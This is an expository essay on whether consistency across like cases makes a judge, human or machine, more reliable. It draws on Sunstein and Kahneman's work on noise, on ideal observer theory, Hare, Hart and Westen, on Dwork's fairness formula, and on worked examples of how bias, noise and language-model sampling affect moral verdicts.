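# Consistency across cases as a criterion of reliable moral judgment

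## The argument that a consistent machine could be the better moral judge

Consistency across cases means giving like cases the same verdict. A verdict is a judge's answer on a case, such as "wrong", "guilty" or "18 months", and a judge can be anyone who gives one, such as a magistrate, a benefits official or a friend asked for advice. Moral philosophers and lawyers have long considered consistency a mark of a good judge. More recently, some of them have argued that computers could be more consistent than people and, at least in this respect, better judges.

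Suppose that two people flee the same town for the same reason, cross the same border and ask for asylum on the same grounds. Judge Smith hears one of them and refuses. Judge Jones hears the other and grants the claim. Smith and Jones are the names that Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard, gave to a strict judge and a lenient one in a 2023 interview with The Regulatory Review, where he compared such a system to a lottery. The Los Angeles Review of Books, in its review of *Noise*, a 2021 book that Sunstein wrote with Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony, imagines something starker: one judge grants parole in 5 percent of cases and another grants it in 95 percent of the same cases. At least nine prisoners in ten would then go free or stay in prison according to which judge they drew. (The figures are the reviewer's illustration, not a measurement.)

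The argument for the machine starts from cases like these:

1. Like cases should get the same verdict.
2. Human judges often give like cases different verdicts, because of features that should make no difference.
3. A machine could do this less often.
4. A judge who does this less often is more reliable, other things equal.

So a machine could be a more reliable moral judge than a human being.

Two terms in the argument need defining. Like cases are cases that do not differ in any morally relevant feature, meaning any feature that can properly make a difference to the verdict. For example, whether the applicant faces torture at home is morally relevant, but which judge was on duty is not. "Reliable" means that the judge's verdicts tend to be right. Statisticians also call an instrument reliable if it gives the same reading each time, right or wrong. In that sense, premise 4 would be true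 by definition and the conclusion would hardly be worth stating.

The conclusion is only that a consistent machine could be a better moral judge than a less consistent judge who is otherwise equal. Someone can accept this and still want people to decide asylum claims, perhaps with a machine advising them. Sunstein himself distinguishes algorithms that advise from algorithms that decide, and calls the second use more controversial.

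### Where the premises draw fire

Hardly anyone rejects premise 1, but people disagree about which cases are alike. Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu, two Oxford philosophers whose proposal for a moral machine is discussed below, give an example of human inconsistency. Governments imposed military quarantines during outbreaks of plague in Zaire and India in the 1990s, but imposed none for HIV, tuberculosis or malaria, which sicken and kill more people. They attribute the difference to the psychological effect of a sudden outbreak. A critic can answer that the cases were never alike, since mosquitoes carry malaria and a military quarantine does little to stop them. Showing that a judge is inconsistent therefore requires first saying which differences matter. Particularists, who hold that moral judgment does not depend on a supply of general moral principles, go further. They think a feature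 that counts against an act in one case may count in its favour in another, so no list drawn up in advance will settle which cases are alike. They can accept that two cases identical in every respect deserve the same verdict, but add that such pairs almost never occur.

Premise 2 is partly a claim of fact. Sunstein gives three reasons why verdicts differ. Some judges are more severe than others overall. Judges also differ in which claims they doubt, so that one is reluctant to grant benefits for depression but not for chronic pain, and another is the reverse. And the same judge may be strict when tired and lenient when cheerful. Sunstein calls the result noise, meaning unwanted scatter among verdicts that ought to be the same. Bias, by contrast, is the average distance of a set of verdicts from the right one, in one direction. If Judge Smith refuses too many claims, he is biased, and the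 gap between him and Judge Jones is noise in the court they both serve. We can only learn how large the scatter is by measuring it, but a measurement will not show how much of it is unwanted. The judge who doubts claims of depression may be prejudiced, or she may have a considered view of the medical evidence that her colleague does not share. If the difference comes from a reasonable disagreement about what matters, many people would hesitate to call it a fault.

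The doubts about premise 3 are mostly technical. The premise is clearly true of some machines, such as a printed table that gives the same fine for the same speeding offence every time. It is much less clear that it holds for the systems people now ask for moral advice, because those systems take in free text and can respond to its wording. In *The Misuse of Algorithms in Society* (2023), the economist Stuart Mills accepts most of Sunstein's theory but argues that people must weigh empirical and technical considerations before relying on algorithms to remove bias and noise.

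Premise 4 is the most philosophical. A judge who refuses every asylum claim treats all applicants alike but is wrong about many of them. Defenders of the argument point to the words "other things equal" and argue that, between two judges with the same knowledge and leanings, the more consistent one should do better. Critics reply that other things may not stay equal, because whatever makes a judge consistent may also make the judge worse. Eric Posner, a law professor, gave a version of this reply in an April 2026 lecture, which the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* summarises. In his experiments, AI models applied the rules on which jurisdiction's law governs a dispute with complete consistency and no mistakes, while human judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong. He nonetheless suspected that the models' rigidity was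 a weakness, saying that law students apply rules in the same way and asking whether anyone would want them to be judges.

Defenders of equity, which corrects a general rule where it gives the wrong result in a particular case, have a similar complaint. So do defenders of mercy, which, out of concern for a person, treats them less severely than justice would allow. Another worry is that a single machine that judges everyone will repeat whatever mistake it makes.

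Whether people would accept such a judge is a separate question. Mingda Zhang and Qing Xu argue in *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) that the uniformity of AI verdicts makes courts and the public less willing to accept them. They compile surveys of attitudes to AI in the law and assume that the verdicts are uniform, so their work neither supports nor weakens premise 3.

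### From Aristotle to the artificial moral advisor

The first premise goes back to Aristotle. In Book V of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he ties justice in distributing goods to equality, and says that quarrels arise when equals receive unequal shares or unequals receive equal ones. He adds that everyone agrees shares should follow merit in some sense, but democrats identify merit with free birth, oligarchs with wealth and aristocrats with excellence. Two officials with different standards of merit could therefore each treat equals equally and still disagree about every case.

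Roderick Firth's 1952 paper "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" is a well-known modern source for the idea of consistency as a trait of the judge rather than of the shares. Firth proposed that to call an act right is to say that an ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, for instance with approval. This observer knows every non-ethical fact, can hold all those facts vividly in mind at once, has no personal stake, feels no distorting passion, is consistent, and is in other respects a normal human being. Jason Kawall, who defends theories of this family in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (2006), stresses that on these theories an act is right because the observer would approve of it, not because the observer detects a rightness that was already there.

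The philosopher Richard Brandt, in a list of merits quoted by Kawall, says ideal observer theory explains why people value the advice of knowledgeable, impartial and consistent persons, and why they disown their own earlier opinions once they see that self-interest, inconsistency or ignorance produced them. This is one reason to include consistency among the observer's traits. It also gives the argument for the machine some support, since people do treat inconsistency as a reason to distrust a verdict. But consistency is only one of six traits, and a judge that was consistent but neither knowledgeable nor impartial would bear very little resemblance to Firth's observer.

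Not everyone accepts Firth's list. He left out love and compassion because he thought they do not make someone a better judge, "however superior as a person", and that whatever they add to judgment comes from the knowledge and disinterestedness that go with them. Michael Campbell's *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory* (2018) quotes this passage and proposes a different observer, who is well informed, rational and benevolent. This observer shares almost nothing with Firth's except perhaps a kind of rationality. If Campbell is right, a consistent machine that does not care about anyone's welfare lacks the most important quality in a moral judge.

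Another old objection is that no human being could be an ideal observer, or even know what one would think. Kawall answers that people need only predict the observer's reactions reliably, just as they can predict what a bat will do without having echolocation. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2017), Giubilini and Savulescu instead propose building something that comes closer to the ideal than people do.

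The two philosophers argue that people often lack the information a moral choice needs, or fail to use it. People also drift from principles they sincerely hold, as when racist intuitions influence the judgments of committed egalitarians. Even when they judge well, they may not act on it. The artificial moral advisor would be software that collects facts, sorts them by moral criteria that its user supplies, and recommends the option that fits those criteria best. If a user who cares about animals asked for a restaurant, it would find one that serves only vegetarian food or meat from non-intensive farms. For users who could not state their principles, it would ask about particular situations and infer rules from the answers. A panel of experts would limit what it could recommend, so that it would not, for example, advise anyone to kill or steal. The philosophers admit that killing or stealing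 is occasionally right and that the advisor would give the wrong advice in those cases, but they regard such cases as too rare to matter much.

Giubilini and Savulescu define the advisor as consistent if it gives the same output whenever it has the same moral criteria, would select the same facts as relevant, and receives the same kind of request. Because this definition relies on the advisor's own selection of relevant facts, an advisor that wrongly treated an asylum applicant's accent as relevant every time would still count as consistent. The criteria also come from the user, and the advice has the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this". If Judge Smith and Judge Jones each gave an advisor his own principles, the two applicants might therefore still receive different verdicts. The advisor would correct each judge's departures from his own standards, but the difference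 between those standards would remain unless some authority chose one set for both judges, and that choice would need its own justification.

In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (2021), Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua August Skorburg use the allocation of scarce kidneys for transplant as their example. They want an AI system that helps people avoid ignorance, confusion and bias, and they combine top-down principles with moral judgments gathered from the bottom up.

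Lawyers came to the same idea through a scandal over sentencing. In 1973 Marvin Frankel, an American federal judge, drew public attention to how differently judges punished similar offenders, and he called for a body of impersonal rules binding on judges as well as everyone else. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein tell the story in *Noise*, in a passage that Heller reproduces in *Impersonal Rules vs Discretion and Kadi Justice*. They remark that Frankel stopped just short of defending the "displacement of people by machines".

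In *Governing by Algorithm?*, Sunstein (2022) argued that algorithms used by government agencies eliminate noise, and to that extent prevent unequal treatment and reduce errors. A year later he told The Regulatory Review that algorithms "give the same answer every time, so they cannot be noisy". He acknowledged that they may be biased, make big mistakes, and carry forward past discrimination that shaped their data. *In Praise of Computation* (2025), which he wrote with Lucia Reisch, lists the absence of noise as one reason why formulas tend to predict better than experts.

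Sunstein's claim holds for what psychologists call mechanical judgment, in which a fixed procedure always gives the same output for the same input. But two cases can be alike in every way that matters and still have different inputs. For example, a formula that scores benefit claims partly by postcode will always give the same claim the same score, yet it can score two claimants differently when they differ only in their address. If the address has no proper bearing on the claim, the formula treats like cases unequally. Freedom from noise in Sunstein's sense therefore satisfies premise 1 only when the inputs leave out, or the procedure ignores, every feature that should not count.

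### What a language model is

Most of the recent debate concerns language models, which are further from a fixed formula than Sunstein's examples. A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible token (a word or piece of a word) is to come next in a given text. Its developers adjust billions of numbers inside the program, called weights, until its predictions fit a very large body of text well. They then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. To produce an answer, the program picks one token, adds it to the text, recomputes the likelihoods and picks the next.

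A model starts from a prompt, which consists of the description of the case, the question, and any instructions from the user or the company. The model's calculation uses all of this text, including the names of the people involved and the order in which the options are listed. A formula for benefit claims takes only a few specified facts, but a prompt is free text, so describing the same case in different words gives the model a different input.

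The model's default setting is usually to pick words by random sampling. If it gives "wrong" a probability of 73 percent and "permissible" 27 percent, it will answer "wrong" in roughly 73 runs out of 100, and two runs on the same prompt will agree only about 61 percent of the time. This variation is a counterpart to occasion noise, the noise that comes from one judge deciding the same case differently at different times. When the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, chance can also affect the reasoning, since one different word near the start may change what follows.

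The temperature setting controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. The program gives every candidate word a score, divides the scores by the temperature, and turns them into probabilities, each proportional to e raised to the divided score. Suppose "wrong" and "permissible" are the only candidates and "wrong" scores one point higher. At temperature 1 the odds in favor of "wrong" are e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1, which is the 73 percent above. At temperature 0.5 the gap doubles and "wrong" comes up 88 percent of the time. At temperature 2 the gap halves and it comes up 62 percent of the time. Temperature zero is a special case in which the program always takes the highest-scoring word, so the same prompt should always yield the same answer, though small rounding differences in the hardware can still change it occasionally.

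Setting the temperature to zero makes a model look more like Sunstein's algorithm, but it removes the variation between runs without changing the model's underlying probabilities. A model that gives "wrong" a 51% probability and the alternative 49% will now return "wrong" on every run, just like a model that gives it 99%, yet a trivial change in the prompt may be enough to change the first model's verdict. Testers who want to know how stable a model's moral verdicts are therefore also reword a case and check whether the verdict stays the same.

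A model version is the program with one particular set of weights. Developers replace versions often, sometimes without changing the product name, and a new version can answer the same question differently. Two applicants whose cases went to the same product six months apart may therefore have been judged by different versions.

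## What it means to judge like cases alike

People call a judge consistent in at least six senses, and a judge can be consistent in some of them but not others. Two thefts illustrate the differences. Webb, who has no earlier convictions, takes a $400 bicycle from an open garage and sells it, and the judge gives him three months in prison. Hale's theft matches Webb's except for one detail, which changes with each comparison.

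### Six ways of being consistent

In the simplest comparison, the two cases are identical. A month after sentencing Webb, the judge receives a copy of his file, fails to recognise it, and again decides on three months. This is test–retest stability, which psychologists measure by how often a judge gives the same verdict when the same case comes up again. Researchers can test language models in the same way. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) asked four models each question six times and scored the answers by their entropy, which is zero when a model always picks the same action and rises as its choices spread out. With two possible actions, a five-to-one split scores about 0.45 and an even split 0.69. The models were generally consistent, though OpenAI's o3 varied more than the rest. Repeating a question shows how steadily a model answers it, but not how the model would respond to a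 rewording.

Now suppose that Hale's theft is identical to Webb's but goes before a different judge. If he also gets three months, the two judges agree. Agreement is a property of a group of judges, and the group can lack it even when each member is steady. Judge Smith might always give six months for this theft, while Judge Jones always gives three. Members of a group can also agree without each being steady, at least in their general values. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) reports that leading language models have remarkably similar moral preferences but lack consistency.

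If Hale lived on a different street, or the clerk listed the facts of his case in a different order, a judge who is indifferent to irrelevant features would still give him three months. Researchers usually measure this indifference by the flip rate, the share of cases in which the verdict changes after a change that should not matter. If a researcher retypes 100 files with new addresses and 12 sentences change, the flip rate is 12 percent. *VAL-Bench* (2025) argues that this matters in language models because a model whose answers shift with the framing of a question makes its users' beliefs depend on how they happened to ask. But the flip rate is informative only if the researcher was right that the change should not matter. Few would dispute this for street names, but if the new file mentions that Hale apologised to the owner, a changed sentence may reflect good judgment.

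Suppose next that Hale's bicycle was worth $420. The two cases are no longer quite alike, but hardly anyone would accept three months for Webb and three years for Hale. Here a consistent judge gives similar verdicts on similar cases. Luptáková (2025), in *Inconsistency in moral judgements*, uses "case-case inconsistency" for a failure of this kind, in which people's views are inconsistent across cases that require similar moral trade-offs.

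A judge can also be inconsistent in a single case. Suppose she says she punishes only the harm done to the victim, then gives Hale six months because he showed no remorse. Her verdict does not fit her stated principle. In *Incoherent by Design*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) looked for this fault in three fairly small language models. They told each model to reason from one moral theory, such as utilitarianism, and asked it three questions about the same scenario. They turned the answers into logical formulas, with symbols for "obligatory", "permissible" and "forbidden", and checked each pair for contradictions. The contradiction rate ranged from negligible to 78 percent, depending on the theory and the scenario. However, the three questions raised slightly different moral tensions, so some of the apparent contradictions may be reasonable answers to different questions. Another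 AI system and human annotators shared the work of translating the answers into logic, which could also have introduced mistakes.

Delphi, an AI system that its developers trained on people's ethical judgments, is a clearer case. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code* (2022) reports that Delphi disagreed with the statement that an action can never be wrong if it conforms to the traditions of society. It also disagreed with the statement that such an action may be wrong, even though one of the two statements has to be true.

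Finally, twenty years might pass between the thefts. The judge has come to believe that short prison terms turn petty thieves into habitual ones, and she sentences Hale to community service. Her judgments have not been stable over time, but few people would call this a defect if she had good evidence for her new belief. Most would call it one if she had merely grown bored with theft cases. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Moral Change or Noise*. They think AI systems that learn from people's moral preferences should follow legitimate changes in people's moral reasoning and ignore changes that come from inattention, cognitive bias or other arbitrary factors.

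Researchers often report several of these qualities as "consistency". In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models and counted 28 that assess consistency, a category that includes both repeated questions and similar scenarios. Two of those 28 papers could both report that a model is consistent after testing quite different things.

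The premise that like cases should get the same verdict covers test–retest stability, agreement between judges and indifference to irrelevant features, because the two thefts have the same morally relevant features in each. It does not cover the $420 bicycle unless someone first decides how much a $20 difference matters. A judge can depart from a bad principle or learn from experience without violating the premise.

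### No moral difference without some other difference

One reason to give like cases the same verdict is that whether an act is wrong depends on the other facts about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* gives the example of a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. If a second embezzlement involved the same sum, method, use of the proceeds and consequences, and an equally trusting client, it seems impossible that the first could be wrong and the second not. Philosophers call this relation supervenience. Vayrynen (2016) states its core idea as that things cannot differ in one respect without differing in some other respect, and applies it to goodness and reasons for action as well as to right and wrong.

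If moral features supervene on the other facts, a judge who condemns Webb's theft and approves an exact duplicate has made at least one mistake. This supports the premise without relying on any particular theory of what makes theft wrong.

R. M. Hare, a British moral philosopher, reached a similar conclusion from the meaning of moral words. He thought that moral statements prescribe conduct, as orders do, but also invoke universal principles that apply to all similar cases (Price, 2018, *Hare, Richard Mervyn (1919–2002)*). Someone who says "you ought to shut the door" has to accept that anyone in a situation just like this one ought to do the same, whereas someone who says "shut the door" takes no position on any other door. Hare called this feature universalizability. It concerns what people commit themselves to when they make a moral judgment, while supervenience concerns the moral facts.

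Hare used the requirement to judge like cases alike as a method of argument. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), he imagined a man who wants to imprison someone for an unpaid debt but also owes money to a third person. If he says that he ought to imprison his debtor, he must also say that his own creditor ought to imprison him, unless he can find a relevant difference between the two debts. Most people in his position would rather withdraw the judgment.

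Hare thought that universal principles can be complex. "Never steal" and "never steal except to feed a starving child when no one will give you food" are equally universal, because neither refers to a particular person. A judge can therefore accept universalizability and still make many exceptions.

EBSCO's *Universal prescriptivism* mentions a common objection, that immoral judgments can pass Hare's test too. Hare discussed a Nazi who sincerely wants the state to kill all Jews and accepts that it should kill him if he turns out to be one. He called such people fanatics and believed they were rare. But the fanatic's judgments are universal, and he cannot discover his mistake from the logic of the word "ought".

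The other difficulty is that the requirement is too easy to meet. No two real cases are alike in every respect. Webb stole on a Tuesday and Hale on a Wednesday, so a judge who gives them different sentences has not violated supervenience, and she can escape the charge of inconsistency by saying that the day matters. Her answer is absurd, but explaining why requires the moral claim that the day of the week is irrelevant to the seriousness of a theft, and that claim follows from neither supervenience nor universalizability.

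### Is "treat like cases alike" empty?

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that "treat like cases alike" must remain "an empty form" until people establish which resemblances and differences are relevant. He held that justice has a constant part, the maxim itself, and a varying part, the criterion for deciding when cases are alike for a given purpose. He compared justice to words such as "tall", whose standard depends on the kind of thing described. A tall child may be the same height as a short man. When a court applies a law, the law itself supplies much of the criterion. For example, a statute that grades theft by the value of the goods makes that value relevant, but not the street where the thief lives. But when people ask whether the statute is just, they have to find the criterion elsewhere.

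Peter Westen, an American law professor, raised a more basic objection. In *The Empty Idea of Equality*, Westen (1982) argues that the principle of treating like cases alike has lasted for thousands of years because it has no content. To decide whether Webb and Hale are alike, a judge needs a standard that specifies which features matter and what treatment follows from them. Suppose the standard is that first offenders who steal goods worth less than $500 should get three months. The judge can apply it to each man separately and give both three months without comparing them, so the instruction to treat them alike adds nothing. Burton, in *Comment on "Empty Ideas"*, quotes Westen's conclusion that statements of equality "necessarily collapse into" simpler statements of rights. Westen also thought that talk of equality breeds confusion and that lawyers should give it up.

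The argument has some practical force in American constitutional law. The Constitution guarantees everyone the equal protection of the laws, but the government may still treat people differently. A state may, for example, license drivers who can see and refuse those who cannot. A court cannot determine from the idea of equality alone which people are "similarly situated". In *Is Equal Protection Like Oakland*, Cohen agrees with Westen that, at least sometimes, courts can make sense of their equal protection decisions only by bringing in values from outside the idea of equality.

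Westen's critics replied that he had proved less than he claimed. *In Defense of Equality* argues that he shows only that equality is insufficient by itself, which was obvious, and not that it is meaningless. It adds that only the idea of equality tells us that treating people differently matters at all. A supporter of Westen can answer that a correct standard, correctly applied to each person, already rules out unjustified differences. That answer works well when the standard allows only one verdict, but standards often allow several.

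*Is Equality a Totally Empty Idea* points out that Westen's thesis is absolute, so one counterexample would defeat it. The two thefts offer a possible one. Suppose the law allows three to nine months for this offence, and no fact about the theft makes one sentence in that range more fitting than another. The judge gives Webb three months and Hale nine. Hale cannot complain that nine months is too long in itself, because it would have been acceptable if Webb had also received nine. His complaint is that the judge treated him worse than Webb for no reason. Westen could reply that Hale has a right not to get more than others get for the same act. But we would still have to compare his sentence with Webb's to know what this right gives him.

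This seems to me the best answer to Westen, although it covers only cases where the standard leaves room for choice.

Westen's analysis holds when only one verdict is right. If three months is the correct sentence and Hale gets nine, the judge has wronged him no matter what happened to Webb.

The principle is also useful when nobody has a complete standard. A judge who gives Webb three months and Hale nine has to name a difference between them or change one of the sentences. If she names Hale's lack of remorse, others can ask whether that justifies six more months and whether she gave it the same weight in earlier cases. The principle does not settle which differences are relevant, but it gives people a reason to look for them, and people often find out what they think is relevant by comparing cases in this way.

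### Putting a number on likeness

Computer scientists have turned the maxim into a formula. Cynthia Dwork, Moritz Hardt and colleagues did so in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), with decisions in mind such as which people should see an advertisement for a credit card. Their condition limits how far two verdicts may differ by how far the two cases differ:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ L · d(x, y)

Here x and y are two cases, M(x) and M(y) are the verdicts on them, d is the distance between the cases, D is the distance between the verdicts, and L is a constant. Dwork and colleagues leave out L because d can be scaled to include it. Two cases at distance zero must get the same verdict, and cases that are close together must get verdicts that are close together.

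Suppose that Webb, as before, had no earlier convictions and got three months for stealing a $400 bicycle. Hale, who had one earlier conviction, got nine months for stealing a bicycle of the same value. Cole, who had no convictions, got five months for stealing a $1,000 bicycle. Let L be one month per point of distance. One could measure the distance between two cases by the difference in value alone, at one point per $100, by the difference in criminal record alone, at eight points per conviction, or by the sum of the two.

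| Pair | Gap between sentences | Largest gap allowed, counting value only | Counting record only | Counting both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and Hale | 6 months | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Webb and Cole | 2 months | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Hale and Cole | 4 months | 6 | 8 | 14 |

If only value counts, the judge has treated Webb and Hale inconsistently. If only the record counts, the judge has treated Webb and Cole inconsistently instead. If both count, all three sentences are consistent. The sentences are the same each time, so the disagreement is entirely about whether stolen value and past convictions should affect punishment, and by how much. Halving the constant would also change the result when both features count, because the allowed gap between Webb and Hale would fall to four months and their sentences differ by more than that.

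A bad measure of distance can also allow unfair prison sentences to satisfy the formula. If it puts two neighbourhoods eight points apart, a judge may add eight months to a sentence because the defendant lives in one rather than the other. Dwork and colleagues knew that the measure had to come from outside the formula. They suggested that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and they wanted it to be public and open to revision. The formula therefore still depends on Hart's varying criterion, in the form of the distance function d.

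The formula also covers only half of the old maxim that like cases should be treated alike and unlike cases differently. It limits how much verdicts can differ but never requires them to differ, so a judge who gives every thief three months, whether for stealing a bicycle or a family's life savings, satisfies it under any measure of distance. Aristotle thought it just as unfair to give unequal people equal shares.

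Yes-or-no verdicts raise a further problem. Suppose a judge must either imprison a thief or let him go, and she imprisons everyone who stole more than $500. Thefts of $499 and $501 are almost identical, yet they get opposite verdicts. Any judge who always decides the same file the same way must switch verdicts somewhere on the scale, unless she gives every thief the same verdict. Dwork and colleagues deal with this by letting verdicts be probabilities. If the chance of prison may rise by at most one percentage point for every extra $10 stolen, it could climb from zero at $100 to certainty at $1,100. Thefts of $499 and $501 would then carry nearly the same risk. But a $600 thief would have a 50 percent chance of prison, so two identical $600 thieves would get different verdicts half the time. For yes-or-no questions such as whether to grant asylum, treating similar cases similarly can therefore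 mean that identical cases no longer always get the same verdict. Prison terms avoid the problem because they can increase gradually.

### Can inconsistency be justified?

If the kinds of consistency can conflict, a good judge will sometimes have to give one of them up. Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues make a broader claim about language models in *Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They distinguish six notions of moral consistency and argue that, for each, inconsistency is sometimes both justified and desirable. They still regard consistency as a norm, but think other considerations can override it if recognisable moral or contextual reasons justify the departure and the model makes those reasons transparent. They conclude that recent benchmarks, which treat consistency as good without qualification,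 are misguided and may do harm.

The thefts illustrate this for several kinds of consistency. A judge who stops jailing petty thieves because she has learned that jail makes them worse is right to change her sentencing over time. Judges in two countries may properly disagree about Webb's sentence if their legislatures have chosen different penalties. Acting inconsistently with one's principles can also be right, and Huckleberry Finn is the well-known example. He sincerely believes that he ought to turn in the escaped slave Jim, but he cannot bring himself to do it, and his act is better than his principles.

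It can be right to give different verdicts even in two identical cases. Suppose Webb and Hale both need treatment for addiction and the programme has one place left. Tossing a coin is fairer than leaving the place empty, and it treats them alike in that each has the same chance.

Violating indifference to irrelevant features is harder to justify. If there is a good reason to let Hale's apology lower his sentence, then the apology was relevant, and the judge has not treated like cases differently. She has only departed from someone's list of what makes cases alike. This suggests that many justified inconsistencies are evidence that a benchmark's designers drew up the wrong list, not exceptions to the maxim. They support the complaint of Stenseke and colleagues about benchmarks, but they do not undermine the first premise of the argument for the machine.

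A deeper reason for doubt is value pluralism, the view that truths about value need not form a single consistent whole. By contrast, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, hopes that language models can learn from flawed data because all true things are connected in a "relatively simple web of truth" (quoted in Queloz 2025). On the pluralist view, mercy and deterrence may both be real values that recommend different sentences for Webb, with no common scale to weigh them on. If the pluralists are right, a judge whose verdicts all follow from one set of principles may have left out some values. But pluralism does not license her to be merciful to Webb and stern with Hale when their thefts are the same. Even if each sentence is defensible on its own, Hale can still object to being treated more harshly than Webb.

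The exceptions also don't justify a language model sentencing Webb to three months and Hale to nine because it sampled a different word early in its answer. No moral or contextual reason explains that difference, so the model has none to disclose. If it gives one anyway, a tester can give it the same file again and see whether the reason still leads to the same sentence.

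## What consistency shows about being right

The fourth premise of the argument for the machine is that, other things equal, a judge who less often gives different verdicts in like cases is more reliable. When verdicts are numbers, such as prison terms, we can work out when this is true with some short algebra.

### The error formula

Suppose the right sentence for a certain burglary is 12 months. Half the judges in a court give 6 months for it and the other half give 18. The average is 12, so the court has no bias, but it has a good deal of noise. Statisticians measure noise by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the average sentence. Every judge here is 6 months from the average, so the standard deviation is 6 months.

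Accuracy depends on the distance from the right verdict instead. The usual measure, mean squared error, is the average of the squares of those distances. Write v for one judge's verdict, m for the average verdict and t for the right one. A judge's miss then has two parts:

v − t = (v − m) + (m − t)

Squaring both sides gives

(v − t)² = (v − m)² + 2(v − m)(m − t) + (m − t)²

Now average over all the judges. The first term on the right becomes the square of the standard deviation. The last is the same for every judge and equals the square of the bias. The middle term disappears, because m − t is constant and distances from an average always average to zero. So

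mean squared error = bias² + noise²

In Evan Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, Kahneman calls this equation "completely trivial" but extremely important, because people already regard bias as a big problem and the equation gives noise equal weight.

The court's error is 0 + 36 = 36. A machine that gives every such burglar 15 months has a bias of 3 and no noise, so its error is 9. A machine that always gives 19 months has an error of 49, which is higher than the court's. In this example, a perfectly consistent machine has a lower error than the judges only if its sentence is off by less than 6 months.

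The 19-month machine's bias differs from the court's, so it is not a counterexample to premise 4. If two judges have the same bias, the less noisy one always has the smaller error.

That result depends on squaring the errors, which makes one miss of 6 months as bad as four misses of 3. Someone might instead count only the months served beyond the right sentence, and weigh each month equally. The court gives half its burglars 6 months too many and the 15-month machine gives all of them 3 too many, so both average 3 excess months per burglar. Squaring makes sense if one long excess is worse than several short ones with the same total.

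Yes-or-no verdicts are a further problem for the premise. Suppose an applicant ought to get asylum, and count a grant as 1 and a refusal as 0. If 70 percent of judges would grant the claim, the average verdict is 0.7. The squared bias is 0.09 and the squared noise is 0.21, which add up to 0.30, the share of judges who get the case wrong. But a machine cannot remove the noise and keep the bias, because it would have to grant seven-tenths of the claim. If it follows the majority of judges, it gets this case right every time. If only 30 percent of judges would grant the claim, the same machine refuses every time, and the error rate rises from 70 percent to 100. So making a yes-or-no judge perfectly consistent helps if the judge is usually right about a case and hurts if the judge is usually wrong. Setting a language model's temperature to zero has the same effect.

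### Level, pattern and occasion noise

In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein name the sources of scatter that Sunstein listed. Differences in the judges' average severity are level noise, and lasting differences in which cases they treat more harshly are stable pattern noise. Day-to-day changes in a single judge are occasion noise.

The squares of these parts add up, as bias and noise do. Suppose Judge Smith and Judge Jones give these sentences on average, in months:

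| | Burglary | Fraud | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 17 | 21 | 19 |
| Jones | 7 | 19 | 13 |

Smith's average is 3 months above the midpoint of 16 and Jones's is 3 below it, so the level noise squared is 9. If the judges differed only in severity, Smith would be 3 months above the pair's average for each crime, at 15 for burglary and 23 for fraud. Each of his actual sentences is 2 months away from these figures, and Jones's sentences are also 2 months away from what his severity alone would predict. The stable pattern noise squared is therefore 4, which brings the total to 13. If each judge's sentences also vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 2, occasion noise squared adds another 4.

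One way to remove the noise is to send every case to Smith. Suppose 12 months is right for the burglary, and ignore the day-to-day variation. With both judges sitting, the bias on burglaries is zero and the noise is 5, for an error of 25. With either Smith or Jones alone, the noise is zero and the bias is 5, so the error is still 25. In general, giving every case to one judge picked at random turns level noise and stable pattern noise into bias, and the error stays the same on average. Only the removal of occasion noise is a clear gain. A machine therefore has to do more than act as one consistent judge. It could give the sentence the judges would give on average, which removes their noise and keeps only the bias they share.

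Noise harms prisoners even when the court has no bias. The harsh sentences and the lenient ones cancel out in the prison budget, but a burglar who serves 6 months too many gets nothing back when a stranger serves 6 too few.

Errors can cancel when several judges decide the same case. If four judges from the first court chose their sentences independently and the burglar served the average, the squared noise would fall from 36 to 9, making the panel as accurate as the machine that always gives 15 months.

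### What agreement and disagreement prove

If two cases are alike and only one verdict is right for them, a judge who gives them different verdicts has made at least one mistake. Giving them the same verdict does not prove that she is right, because she could be wrong both times.

Suppose a judge gives yes-or-no verdicts on 100 pairs of like cases, and the verdicts differ in 20 pairs. Exactly one verdict in each of those pairs is wrong, so at least 20 of the 200 verdicts are wrong. In the other 80 pairs, anywhere from none to all 160 verdicts could be wrong, so the judge's error rate is between 10 and 90 percent. If the verdicts never differed, the error rate could be anything from 0 to 100 percent.

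The same holds for prison terms. Since the squared bias is never negative, a court whose sentences have a standard deviation of 6 has an error of at least 36, whatever the right sentence is. This is why Kahneman recommends a noise audit, in which an organisation gives one realistic case to many people who do the same job and measures how much their answers vary. He told Nesterak that "you don't have to know the correct answer" to do this. Without the correct answer, however, the bias remains unknown. In Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, teams of five friends fire at a target, each team sharing a rifle, and one team's shots land close together but away from the bull's-eye. Anyone who saw the bullet holes but not the bull's-eye might think the team had shot accurately.

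Agreement can still be evidence of a correct verdict if the judges are independent and usually right. Suppose two judges each get 70 percent of yes-or-no cases right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be right 49 percent of the time and both wrong 9 percent, so when they agree they are right about 84 percent of the time. If each is right only 40 percent of the time, their agreed verdicts are right just 31 percent of the time. A judge who repeats her own verdict provides much weaker evidence than a second judge who agrees with her, since anything that misled her the first time will probably mislead her again.

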